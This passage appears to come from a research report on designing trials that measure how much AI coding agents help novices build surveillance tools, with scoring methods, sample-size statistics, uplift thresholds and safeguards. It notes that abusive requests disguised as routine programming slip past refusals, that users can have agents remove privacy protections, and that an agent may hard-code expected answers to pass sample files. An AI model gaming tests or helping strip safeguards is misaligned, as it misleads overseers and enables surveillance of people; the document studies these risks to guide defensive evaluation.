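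Asking participants at the end what they think the study was for will show how many guessed its purpose. Early departures and long idle periods in the web group are signs of discouragement. Some people may refuse to join a trial that could leave them without AI, so the researchers should also record who declines and why.

**Tasks that everyone or nobody finishes** can't show a difference between the groups. Pilot sessions should reveal such tasks, but don't always. Relying on pilot tests and expert advice, Hong and colleagues underestimated how hard the laboratory work would be, and on the second day they had to relax the rule for moving on from the first task. A surveillance trial should therefore also score intermediate steps, defined in advance, such as getting any program to run, reading the data and producing a first list of names.

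The quickest pilot is to run the agent alone on each task. AI models can also play the participants, and a simulated novice can expose an ambiguous instruction or a missing file. The 12 researchers who tried the tool in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) thought one of its uses was to find problems before data collection. A simulated novice poorly predicts how often real novices get stuck, because the underlying model knows how to program, so at least about ten people should also try the tasks without AI.

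If the agent finishes every task in minutes, nearly everyone in the agent group will probably succeed, which isn't necessarily a flaw in the trial. Uplift then depends almost entirely on the web group's success rate, so the researchers should move participants from the agent group to the web group to measure that rate more precisely. They could also require greater accuracy or add the second session on upkeep to find out where the agent stops helping.

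## Deciding whether a finished tool works

A tool can run without doing its job. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten people with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Seven eventually passed all three days' checks, which relied mainly on whether bacteria had grown overnight. A later chemical test found the protein in only five of the seven samples.

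Demonstrations of software are unreliable because the builder chooses what to show. A face search tool that correctly names three of its builder's friends may have such a loose cut-off that it would match almost any face to someone. A coding agent can also write the expected answers for the sample files into the program, which then works only on those files.

### Scoring on hidden data

Before the trial, researchers should divide the data into a practice set, which participants receive with some of the correct answers, and a hidden set, which they never see. For face search, the hidden set should use video from another day and a different list of people. Each participant should hand in one tool and get no score until the trial ends, because anyone who can test a tool repeatedly on the hidden set can adjust the tool to fit that set.

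At the deadline, researchers copy each tool and run it on the hidden data. The assessors shouldn't know whether a tool's builder had an agent. Code written by an agent can be easy to recognise, so a technician should run the tools and give the assessors only numbered output files. A script can do most of the scoring.

Some tools will fail for trivial reasons, such as a wrong folder name. Researchers should decide beforehand which repairs the technician may make, allow the same repairs in every group, and report the results with and without repairs.

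### Two kinds of face recognition error

Besides making false matches, a face recognition tool can fail to match two pictures of the same person (a miss). A stricter cut-off gives fewer false matches but more misses. NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that similarity scores are not probabilities and that each algorithm has its own scale. If an agent replaces the model in a tool but keeps the old cut-off, the tool may still run but make far more errors.

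The number of false matches also depends on how many faces the tool searches. With a false match rate $f$ and $N$ people on the list, a search for someone who isn't on it returns $Nf$ wrong candidates on average. The chance of at least one, as NIST (2022) calculates it, is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

For a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| People on the list | Wrong candidates per search | Chance of at least one |
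|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

A tool too inaccurate for searching a national database could therefore be adequate for a shop's list of 500 people. But the shop's camera runs a new search for every customer. If 10,000 people who aren't on the list walk past, the tool raises about 50 false alerts. Suppose ten people on the list also walk past and the tool recognises nine. Its recall, the share of listed people it recognises, is 90%, but its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is only 9 in 59, or about 15%.

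The formula assumes that the tool compares the new face with each stored face separately. NIST notes that some algorithms adjust their scores to the list or use a faster search method, and that the false alarm rates of these algorithms can stay flat as the list grows. Assessors should therefore test a tool with a list as long as its builder would need.

A small trial can't show that a tool works on large databases. Comparing 20 volunteers who aren't on the list with 40 who are gives 800 pairs. Even if the tool makes no false matches among those pairs, its true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 800, or about 1 in 270. At that rate, a search of a million faces would return more than 3,700 wrong people. Researchers can claim that such a tool works on a list of about 40, but a stronger claim would require many more consenting volunteers or published tests of the same model.

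### What official face recognition tests show

The best models have false match rates far below 1 in 100,000 at a usable cut-off. Even an algorithm ranked 112th in NIST's results for border photographs missed only about 1% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that rate, a search of a million faces would return about one wrong person. Novices may not get a model this good, because the free library in a popular tutorial could be years old. In a talk on the tests, NIST's Patrick Grother lists using outdated algorithms as a risk.

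Poor photographs cause more misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites underexposed photographs of people with dark skin and cameras set at the wrong height for very tall or short people as examples. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, possibly because the model's training photographs included too few people from some groups.

These differences can be large. In one NIST example, an algorithm's cut-off was meant to produce three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. It wrongly matched pairs of Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons, and pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000. If a list held 500 people from the same group as the person searched for, each search would return an average of about seven wrong candidates for the women and 0.03 for the men. NIST recommends choosing the cut-off for whichever group has the most false matches.

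Police in the UK have used a system with a similar problem. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that an official test of searches in the Police National Database found false positive rates of 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. These figures come from a less strict setting, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, and the Home Office says it has bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

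The choice of setting also matters for live cameras. The research centre MCTD notes that a 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's live system found no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at a setting of 0.6 or above. However, strict settings can produce too few false alerts to compare groups. A trial with 60 volunteers would have the same problem and could detect only very large gaps between groups.

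Operators don't always want fewer false matches. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces complained that a more accurate database search gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully argued for keeping the biased version. Assessors should therefore report false matches and misses separately, at several match thresholds, because a single accuracy score weighs the two errors the same way for every operator.

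### Opinion scores

In the opinion scoring task, assessors can compare a tool's labels with the opinions the researchers assigned to the invented accounts and with human readers' judgements. They should report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If the readers judge 900 of 1,000 posts harmless, a program that calls every post harmless agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Assessors should also measure how well the readers agree with each other. If the readers' kappa is 0.7, a tool that reaches 0.7 against each of them does about as well as a person.

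A tool with good average accuracy can still make most of its errors on one group's posts. Hate speech classifiers, for example, have labelled harmless posts in African American English as offensive more often than other harmless posts. To test for this, writers could express the same opinions in standard English, in a regional dialect and in the English of someone who learned it as an adult. Assessors would count how often the tool labels harmless posts as hostile in each version.

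Small error rates on posts add up when the tool scores accounts. Suppose it wrongly labels as hostile 4% of harmless posts in standard English and 16% of those in dialect, and flags an account after labeling one post hostile. If the errors are independent, an account with 20 harmless posts has a 56% chance of being flagged if the posts are in standard English and a 97% chance if they are in dialect. Assessors should therefore measure the tool's accuracy on accounts as well as on posts.

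A tool can agree with human readers and still lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its users think it measures. For example, a tool's scores may match readers' judgments of whether posts are hostile to an organisation. An official may then treat those scores as a forecast of who will join a protest or become violent, although nobody has checked whether they predict either.

Invalid scores still harm people if someone acts on them, as police who score posts may do. Suppose a unit questions the owners of the 1,000 highest-scoring accounts out of 100,000. If the scores are random and real threats are rare, almost all of those people will be harmless. People who hear about the scoring may also stop posting, since they can't tell what would raise their score. False matches in face recognition can cause similar harm, such as getting innocent customers thrown out of a shop. NIST cites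 a US Federal Trade Commission finding that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system generated thousands of false matches.

A trial should record separately whether a tool produces scores and whether those scores are right. A tool that fails the accuracy test would be less useful to a careful investigator but could be just as dangerous to the people it labels. The number of harmless accounts it flags is a better guide to that danger than its overall accuracy.

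### Home locations

For location profiling, assessors can measure the distance between each person's true home and the place the tool chooses. They should report the median because one large error can dominate the mean. If a tool places nine of ten homes within 50 metres and the other 400 kilometres away, the mean error is about 40 kilometres, but the median is at most 50 metres.

Evaluators should also report the share of people whom the tool locates correctly, for example to within 100 metres. That radius might contain a single farmhouse in the countryside but hundreds of flats in a city centre, so a stricter test is whether the tool picks the right building. Workplaces and regular visits need separate scores, since a tool that finds someone's home may not recognise their weekly visit to a clinic.

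Even a simple program can do well on this task, so assessors should compare each tool with a basic rule, such as choosing the place where a phone spends most nights. The difference between the tool and the rule will be clearest for night-shift workers and people with missing data. A good tool should sometimes give no answer, which assessors can count as a missed home but not a wrong one. They can report both precision and recall.

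### When a model can do the analysis

Language models can already do some of the work that a novice would otherwise have to program. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could name people from their posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 users who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, summarised each user's posts and removed names and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web and correctly named 226 people (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

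People who link their accounts openly are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the agent to find fewer people in practice. They argue that wrong guesses should be no more common, because a careful system can decline to answer when the evidence is weak.

They also built a larger system that started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 forum users. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of them, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use a language model. Everyone in this test had an account to find. In practice, many targets won't, and precision will be lower. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets who have an account, $r$ the share of those whom the system matches correctly, $w$ the share whom it matches wrongly, and $g$ the share of people without an account for whom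 it names one anyway. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi)g}$$

With invented values of 45% for $r$, 0.5% for $w$ and 1% for $g$, precision is 99% if every target has an account but only 31% if one in 100 does. The operator can restore precision with a stricter cut-off, but the tool will then find fewer people. In a separate test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a similar system could find about 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

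*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool, AutoProfiler, in which four AI agents plan the work, collect a user's posts, infer personal details and resolve contradictions. The researchers report that it took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per person. They estimate that a human profiler would take an hour, at $30 an hour, and so describe the tool as over 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper.

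The estimate for humans comes from the researchers' own labelling, so a professional might be faster or slower. The comparison also ignores the time needed to build AutoProfiler and check its output. But the costs are for GPT-4 at June 2024 prices, and newer models could make the gap larger.

AutoProfiler's measured accuracy depends on the test. In the test on Reddit users, two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferred details and accepted every one that AutoProfiler had marked as high confidence. They didn't know the users' real details, so this shows only that the inferences seemed right to people reading the same posts. In the test on invented users with known details, the GPT-4 version inferred the correct location 88.1% of the time. This is good enough to narrow a search, but it isn't evidence that AutoProfiler can find someone's home address.

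Du and colleagues also measured how much the software around the model contributed. They masked names and places in tweets from 100 very famous accounts, had AutoProfiler infer personal details and asked GPT-4 to guess who each person was. GPT-4 identified 72% of them when AutoProfiler used only the agent that infers details, and 92% when it used all four agents. The other three agents added only 20 percentage points, so most of the performance came from the model itself, although celebrities are unusually easy for a model to recognise.

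When a model does the analysis, the novice's own program only has to send it each post and save the answer. For a single target, a chat window is enough. Lermen and colleagues point out that the steps in their system look like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking, so some of the novice's requests may not look suspicious.

Researchers need to decide whether a finished tool may use a language model while it runs. If only the agent group's tools can use one, the trial's result will combine help with programming and the model's own skill as an analyst. To separate the two, researchers could give every group's tools the same model during the final test, through a connection that participants can't use as a chatbot while building. They should also record the cost per person analysed, and whether the tool stops working if the AI company closes the account.

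### Milestones

To score intermediate steps as well as finished tools, a surveillance trial could use the following seven milestones, with limits adjusted after pilot sessions.

| Milestone | How assessors test it |
|---|---|
| First output | The program produces any result from the practice files |
| Complete output | It processes all the hidden files and gives results in the required form |
| Better than a basic rule | It beats a rule such as calling every post harmless |
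| Useful accuracy | It meets the pass mark for its intended use, including for each group of people |
| Larger scale | It stays accurate on ten times as much data and finishes in time |
| Repair | Its builder gets it working within two hours after a file type or page layout changes |
| Unattended operation | It runs for 48 hours on a simulated feed and recovers from a lost connection |

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, to show where they get stuck. In its pilot, nine of the ten participants passed the first day on their first attempt, but only four of those nine passed the second day. All four then passed the third. The overall result, four successes in ten, would not have shown that nearly all the difficulty was in the second day's work.

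In a surveillance trial, a participant who can't get face recognition software to run after four hours could receive a working installation and continue. Researchers would count the first milestone as failed and mark the later ones as assisted. They should keep assisted results separate when estimating how many novices could build the whole tool. In the laboratory pilot, experts helped people who were stuck, and the paper warns against treating the pilot's completion rates as ground truth.

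The paper also recommends objective measurements, such as task time, over an observer's impression that a result is good. It suggests recording the number and type of mistakes in each segment. For face search, these might include failed installations, mislabelled pictures and badly chosen cut-offs. If the agent group has fewer failed installations but just as many bad cut-offs, the agent is helping people run the software but not judge its results.

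Tools won't always reach the milestones in order. One could run for 48 hours but give wrong results throughout, while another could be accurate but need restarting every hour. Assessors should therefore test every milestone that a tool can attempt and report the share of each group that reaches it. Adding up the milestones would give these two tools similar totals, even though a stalker might be able to use only the accurate one and a careless police force might act on the other's wrong results.

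## Setting the sample size and analysing the results

A hypothetical trial with invented figures shows how researchers can get from a plan to a decision. It compares a group that has web access with a group that also has a coding agent. Each participant has two eight-hour days to build one of the three surveillance tools, and succeeds if the tool reaches useful accuracy on the hidden data. Face search is the main task.

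### How many people the trial needs

The researchers first have to guess the success rates. They expect 15% of the web group and 45% of the agent group to build a working face search tool. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\left[p_W(1-p_W) + p_A(1-p_A)\right]}{(p_A - p_W)^2}$$

Here $p_W$ and $p_A$ are the expected success rates of the web and agent groups. The term in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no results vary between people. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

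The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. The first is 1.96, for the usual 5% two-sided threshold. At this threshold, a trial of a useless agent would wrongly find a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time. The second is 0.84, for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real. With these values, $n$ is 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.09, or 32.7, so each group needs 33 people.

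| Expected success, web and agent | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 45% | 33 | 56 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 | 233 |
| 15% and 25% | 248 | 420 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the first $z$ to 2.81. The paper recommends this threshold because early studies set precedents and researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. The paper allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

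A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but makes a trial more likely to miss real uplift, which a safety trial also has to avoid. With 33 people per group, the chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 45% falls from 80% at the 5% threshold to about 50% at the 0.5% threshold. Researchers who adopt the stricter threshold should therefore recruit more people.

The guessed success rates affect the sample size more than the threshold does, and they are often poor. Before Hong and colleagues' biology trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. These forecasts were closer than the researchers' own and would have required roughly 115 people per group instead of 75, but they were still far too high. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If two of ten people succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.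 Researchers should calculate the sample size for several baselines and recruit enough people for the least favourable one they consider likely.

The sample size also needs an allowance for dropouts. If 15% leave and dropouts count as failures, the expected success rates fall to about 13% and 38%, and the formula gives 72 people per group. The simpler correction, dividing 56 by 0.85, gives 66, which is too few in this case. The invented trial has 75 people per group (72 rounded up) for each of the three tasks, or 450 in all.

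Even 450 people may be too few to show whether the agent helps some participants more than others. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, such a comparison needs about four times as many people as measuring the main effect. Each half of the sample gives a less precise estimate than the whole sample does, and the difference between the two estimates includes the errors in both.

### Differences, ratios and headlines

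| Task | Web group | Agent group | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | 12 of 75 (16%) | 39 of 75 (52%) | 36 points (22 to 50) | 3.3 (1.9 to 5.7) |
| Opinion scoring | 36 of 75 (48%) | 66 of 75 (88%) | 40 points (27 to 53) | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Location profiling | 2 of 75 (3%) | 12 of 75 (16%) | 13 points (4 to 22) | 6.0 (1.4 to 26) |

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Writing $p_A$ and $p_W$ now for the observed success rates, the interval for the difference is

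$$(p_A - p_W) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_W(1-p_W)}{n}}$$

The interval for the ratio depends on $a$ and $w$, the numbers of successes in the agent and web groups:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_W} \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{w} - \frac{1}{n}}\right)$$

The two measures rank the tasks in opposite orders. In relative terms, the agent helps most with the location profiler, which it makes novices six times as likely to build. In absolute terms, it helps most with opinion scoring, where it adds 40 successes for every 100 people. A newspaper could accurately report either result, but the ratio of six depends on only two successes in the web group. With one more it would be four, and with one fewer it would be twelve.

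Whether the location result is significant also depends on the threshold. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.009, so if the agent had no effect, a difference at least this extreme would occur about 0.9% of the time. The result is significant at the 5% threshold but not at the 0.5% one. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report the exact p-value and describe the strength of the evidence, for example as "suggestive", instead of declaring a pass or a fail.

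The main analysis should include all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the difference on one laboratory task narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis of all participants. Among only those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But AI access could itself have affected who kept attending, so random assignment no longer fully protects the second comparison from bias.

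Researchers can separately estimate the effect on people who used the agent. If 90% of the agent group used it and nobody in the web group did, the face search effect among users would be 36/0.9, or 40 points. This assumes that having access without using it makes no difference.

### Time, with unfinished attempts included

Participants hand in one tool at the end, which doesn't show when it first worked. To find out, researchers can save a copy of each participant's work every hour and score the copies after the trial. The completion time is the hour of the earliest copy that passes and is followed only by copies that also pass.

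In the invented results for face search, the 12 finishers in the web group took 11 hours on average and the 39 in the agent group took 10. These averages leave out everyone who didn't finish, and so does Aguirre and colleagues' comparison of completion times.

A better measure is the restricted mean time, the average time people spend without a working tool up to the limit:

$$\text{restricted mean} = \int_0^{16} S(t)\,dt$$

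$S(t)$ is the share of the group that still has no working tool after $t$ hours. If everyone stays to the end, the restricted mean is the average time with each unfinished attempt counted as 16 hours. It is (12 × 11 + 63 × 16)/75, or 15.2 hours, for the web group and 12.9 hours for the agent group. The agent saves an average of 2.3 hours within the limit.

Hong and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier curves, which count people who leave early only until they leave. This method assumes that those who left would have finished at the same rate as those who stayed, which is unlikely if they left because they were stuck. Researchers should check whether the result changes when they treat every dropout as unfinished at the time limit.

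### Combining the tasks

The three differences average 30 points, with an interval of 23 to 37. This average is more precise than any single result, but it describes none of the tasks well. The gains in opinion scoring and location profiling differ by 27 points, with an interval of 10 to 43, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The average also depends on how researchers weight the tasks. A common method gives more weight to more precise estimates, which lowers the average to 25 points. This puts extra weight on location profiling, where the difference looks precise because nearly everyone failed, but that doesn't make the task more important.

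Hierarchical models, like the one Hong and colleagues used, estimate each task's effect separately and pull it towards the average, most strongly where there is little data. But three tasks are too few to show how much the effect might differ on a fourth. Researchers should choose the weights for any average before seeing the data, and publish each task's results ahead of that average.

### What a null result means

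Suppose a smaller laboratory repeats the face search task with 20 people per group. Three succeed with the web and five with the agent, a difference of 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −15 to 35. A report could truthfully say that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, but the data would barely rule out the 36-point uplift that the larger trial found.

A null result rules out only effects outside its confidence interval. To conclude that uplift is below 10 percentage points, researchers need the top of the interval to be below 10. If 15% of people succeed with or without the agent, a trial needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is weak evidence against moderate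 uplift.

The session records can help explain a null result. In the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment and confused the volunteers. If an agent helps some people and misleads others, the effects could cancel out. A new version of the agent that makes fewer mistakes might produce much more uplift, even though the earlier trial found none.

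### When nearly everyone with an agent succeeds

Uplift can't exceed the web group's failure rate. In the invented opinion-scoring task, 48% of the web group succeed, so even a perfect agent could add only 52 percentage points, and the ratio of the two groups' success rates couldn't exceed 2.1. In the agent group, 88% already succeed, which leaves little room to measure improvements in later agents.

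If nearly every novice with an agent can build a tool that is good enough for a builder with a single target, software is no longer the barrier for such builders. That high success rate is a finding rather than a measurement problem, and making the task harder would obscure it.

For vendors and states, harder versions are worth testing. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to hacking tests now that agents can solve the passive ones. A surveillance equivalent would be an imitation social network that blocks automated collection. Researchers can also measure how many people the tool covers. These invented results are for a newer agent, with the web group unchanged:

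| Accounts scored at the required accuracy | Web group | Agent group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 99% | 51 points |
| 10,000 | 20% | 92% | 72 points |
| 100,000 | 4% | 55% | 51 points |

Participants without a working tool count as failures at every level. Researchers can measure time and cost in the same way, for example as the share of participants who can score 10,000 accounts within a day, or for less than $50 including the value of their own time.

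### Deciding in advance how much uplift is too much

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, provides a detailed model for a decision rule. In its study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. To count as material, the uplift on at least one measure had to meet two conditions:

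1. It was statistically significant at 5%, after a correction that divides the threshold by the number of tests.
2. It was at least 10% of the measure's range.

Both conditions had to hold for people who planned from scratch with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan they had made without it. A separate test compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of past plots. Only the radiological results met the criteria for both material uplift and reliability. After the developers added protections, they retested the model and it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

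Setting both a statistical threshold and a minimum effect in advance would work well for surveillance. With three tasks, the corrected threshold is about 1.7%, and the minimum effect, 10% of the range, is 10 percentage points. All three invented results for building from scratch pass this rule, but location profiling fails the 0.5% threshold. Because the choice of rule can change the result, researchers have to make it before they see the data.

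Separating new tools from improvements to existing ones also makes sense for surveillance, since some operators already have a half-working program. An agent that helps with either could be dangerous, so a surveillance rule shouldn't require it to help with both. In the framework's test of revision, the people who revised their plans with AI had a second day to work on them, but no group had a second day without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. A surveillance trial should randomly assign some of the web group to revise their tools without an agent.

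The framework's criteria for choosing participants don't suit a study of coding agents. Except in the nuclear domain, the framework excludes people with no relevant education because they couldn't act on a model's instructions. A coding agent carries out the instructions itself, so this rule would exclude the novices who might gain most.

The comparison with past plots doesn't suit surveillance studies either. The framework's threshold for successfully deploying a radiological weapon, for example, comes from three of 42 known plots. Many attempts to build surveillance tools never become known, so records of them are far less complete. The comparison also covers only plans made with AI, so it measures the quality of those plans but not how much AI improved them. Surveillance researchers can do better by running the finished tools, whereas the experts could only estimate whether the attack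 plans would work.

The 10% minimum is convenient, but it has no direct connection to harm. A surveillance threshold could start from the number of extra tools that a company or regulator considers unacceptable:

$$U^* = \frac{T}{N \times k}$$

$T$ is that number of tools per year, $N$ is the number of novices who try to build one, and $k$ is the share who could get the data and keep the tool running. If $T$ is 500, $N$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 15%, the threshold is 33 percentage points. If $N$ is 20,000 instead, the threshold falls to 17 points. Nobody knows the real values of $T$, $N$ and $k$, so researchers should publish the threshold for a range of values.

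The face search result of 36 points is above the threshold of 33, but its interval runs from 22 to 50. Reliably distinguishing 36 from 33 would require more than 1,600 people per group, so the rule also has to specify what happens when the interval contains the threshold.

When Anthropic tested Opus 4 in May 2025, it treated uplift of at least 5 times as a significant added risk and 2.8 times or less as acceptable. In groups of 8 to 10 people, average scores for a plan to acquire a biological weapon were 25% without the model and 63% with it. The ratio, 2.53, was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the risk and released the model with stronger protections.

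This example also shows why ratio thresholds need a realistic baseline. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect scores in the other group would have produced a ratio of 4, and no model could have reached the threshold of 5. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant the difference between the groups, which couldn't exceed 0.75.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the highest thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, because companies already act before a model clearly crosses a line. A simple version for surveillance would require extra safeguards unless the whole interval is below the threshold. With a threshold of 33 points, face search and opinion scoring would need extra safeguards but location profiling wouldn't, while a threshold of 17 points would require them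 for all three. Because small trials have wide intervals, this rule would also give companies a reason to run larger trials.

### When the result expires

A trial takes months to plan, approve and publish, and agents can change considerably in that time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its previous estimate of eight months. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year.

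Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that repeating a human trial for every model would be too expensive. Researchers should repeat the cheap runs, in which the AI agent works alone, with each major new model, and repeat the human trial when the results of those runs shift by at least an amount fixed in advance.

For example, suppose the trial's agent completes face search alone in 120 of 200 runs, and its successor does so in 164. The rise is 22 percentage points, with an interval of 13 to 31. If the rule is to run a new human trial after a rise of 10 points, this result clearly triggers one. A large fall in cost or completion time should also trigger one, particularly if the agent already succeeds in nearly every run.

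Agent-alone runs can't detect changes in the people or in the alternatives to AI. Novices may get better at using agents, and a new free product may help the web group. A result from human participants should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if the agent-alone results haven't changed.

Researchers should keep the original web group's results as a fixed reference when they measure a new baseline. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes to the baseline hide a large overall change. If each of six new agents adds five points over the one before, no single comparison reaches a 10-point threshold, even though the total gain is 30 points.

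## Choosing and testing safeguards

If a trial finds more uplift than a provider will accept, the provider can add a safeguard and repeat the trial with an extra group that uses the safeguarded agent. In the invented face search results, 16% of people succeeded with the web and 52% with the agent. If 34% succeed with the safeguarded agent, the safeguard has halved the uplift, from 36 percentage points to 18.

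Blocking every user would remove all the help the agent gives novices building surveillance tools, but it would also block people with lawful tasks. Researchers should therefore also give the safeguarded agent to people with a lawful task, such as sorting wedding pictures with the guests' permission, and measure how many fewer of them succeed and how much longer they take than people using the agent without safeguards.

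Testing every safeguard this way would be expensive. Detecting a fall from 52% to 34% takes 115 people per group, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Providers can test the most promising safeguards on people and judge the rest from their own logs, automated tests and real cases.

### Usage rules

The table compares what four companies prohibit, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026). Lovable builds and hosts apps from users' descriptions.

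| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | No face recognition to track people without consent | No face databases without consent; no live identification in public | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | No specific rule |
| Scoring people | No scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | Only the general ban on monitoring without consent | No specific rule |
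| Profiling movements | No tracking without consent, even from data already collected | No monitoring or profiling of private information without authorisation | No tracking without consent | No finding or publishing of private details without consent |
| Building tools for such uses | Explicitly banned | No separate clause | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| Main exceptions | Consent, journalism, authorised security research, some government contracts | Case-by-case approval | Education, science, art, or a substantial public benefit | Public records and legally obtained information |

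Anthropic's clause on building tools matters most for coding agents because it covers users who only want help to "improve, or enhance" someone else's tracker. Anthropic's older *Usage Policy* (2024) banned tracking people's location or communications without consent but had no such clause. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans using the coding agent Devin to facilitate spyware, communications surveillance or unauthorised monitoring.

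Lovable's rules are harder to apply because they prohibit publishing a person's home address without consent but allow public records, which often contain home addresses. Anthropic's rules also apply to people who use Claude through another company's product, so an app builder that runs on Claude has to follow the stricter rules too.

Even detailed rules can be unclear. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits agents from using face recognition software and doesn't mention consent. The main policy allows analysis that people have consented to, so the wedding photographer can't easily tell whether the task is permitted.

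Rules put little burden on lawful users, but by themselves they stop only people who read and obey them. Nobody seems to have measured how many people do. A trial could show half of the agent group a short notice about surveillance before they start, but participants would probably assume that an approved study had permission for the work. A provider could get a better answer by showing the notice to a random half of users whose projects involve faces or locations.

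### Refusals, questions and safer code

Trained refusals stop most openly abusive requests but miss many that look like routine programming. The full trial would include a relaxed agent group to measure how much these refusals prevent.

A model can also help with a less intrusive version of the tool. A shop that asks for face recognition to measure repeat visits might need only a count of people at the door. Hussain found that ChatGPT rarely suggested privacy-preserving alternatives when it complied with a surveillance request.

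**Asking about purpose** lets an agent respond to an ambiguous request without refusing it. The agent might ask whose movements the file contains and whether those people have agreed, which delays an honest user by about a minute. Users can lie, but an agent that can read the project's files can sometimes notice that the answer doesn't fit, for example if the supposed delivery fleet is one private car. A false answer also gives the provider clearer grounds for banning the user.

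Nobody has published a test of whether such questions reduce the number of abusive tools. In a trial, researchers could give all participants the same files and assign some an abusive purpose and others a lawful one. This would show whether the agent notices inconsistent answers, but not whether questions deter real abusers, since participants playing a role have no reason to feel uneasy about lying.

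**Protective defaults** change the code the agent writes. A face matcher could require a record of consent before it stores a face, ask for a password and delete pictures after 30 days unless the user chooses otherwise. This would mainly help with careless builders, such as an employer who would otherwise keep all pictures forever because nobody thought to delete them.

A malicious builder can ask the agent to remove the protections, much as the Malian consultant had the warrant requirement taken out. The provider could train the agent to treat that request as a warning sign, although some lawful users will also have a reason to make it. There is no direct evidence for this measure either, but researchers can easily test it by checking how many finished tools still delete data on schedule after the second session, in which participants have to repair them.

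### Classifiers that judge a whole project

A single request for a face matcher or a script that reads camera feeds may look harmless even when the whole project shows that the user is tracking one person. A classifier can look for signs of tracking in the conversation so far, the project's files and the agent's actions.

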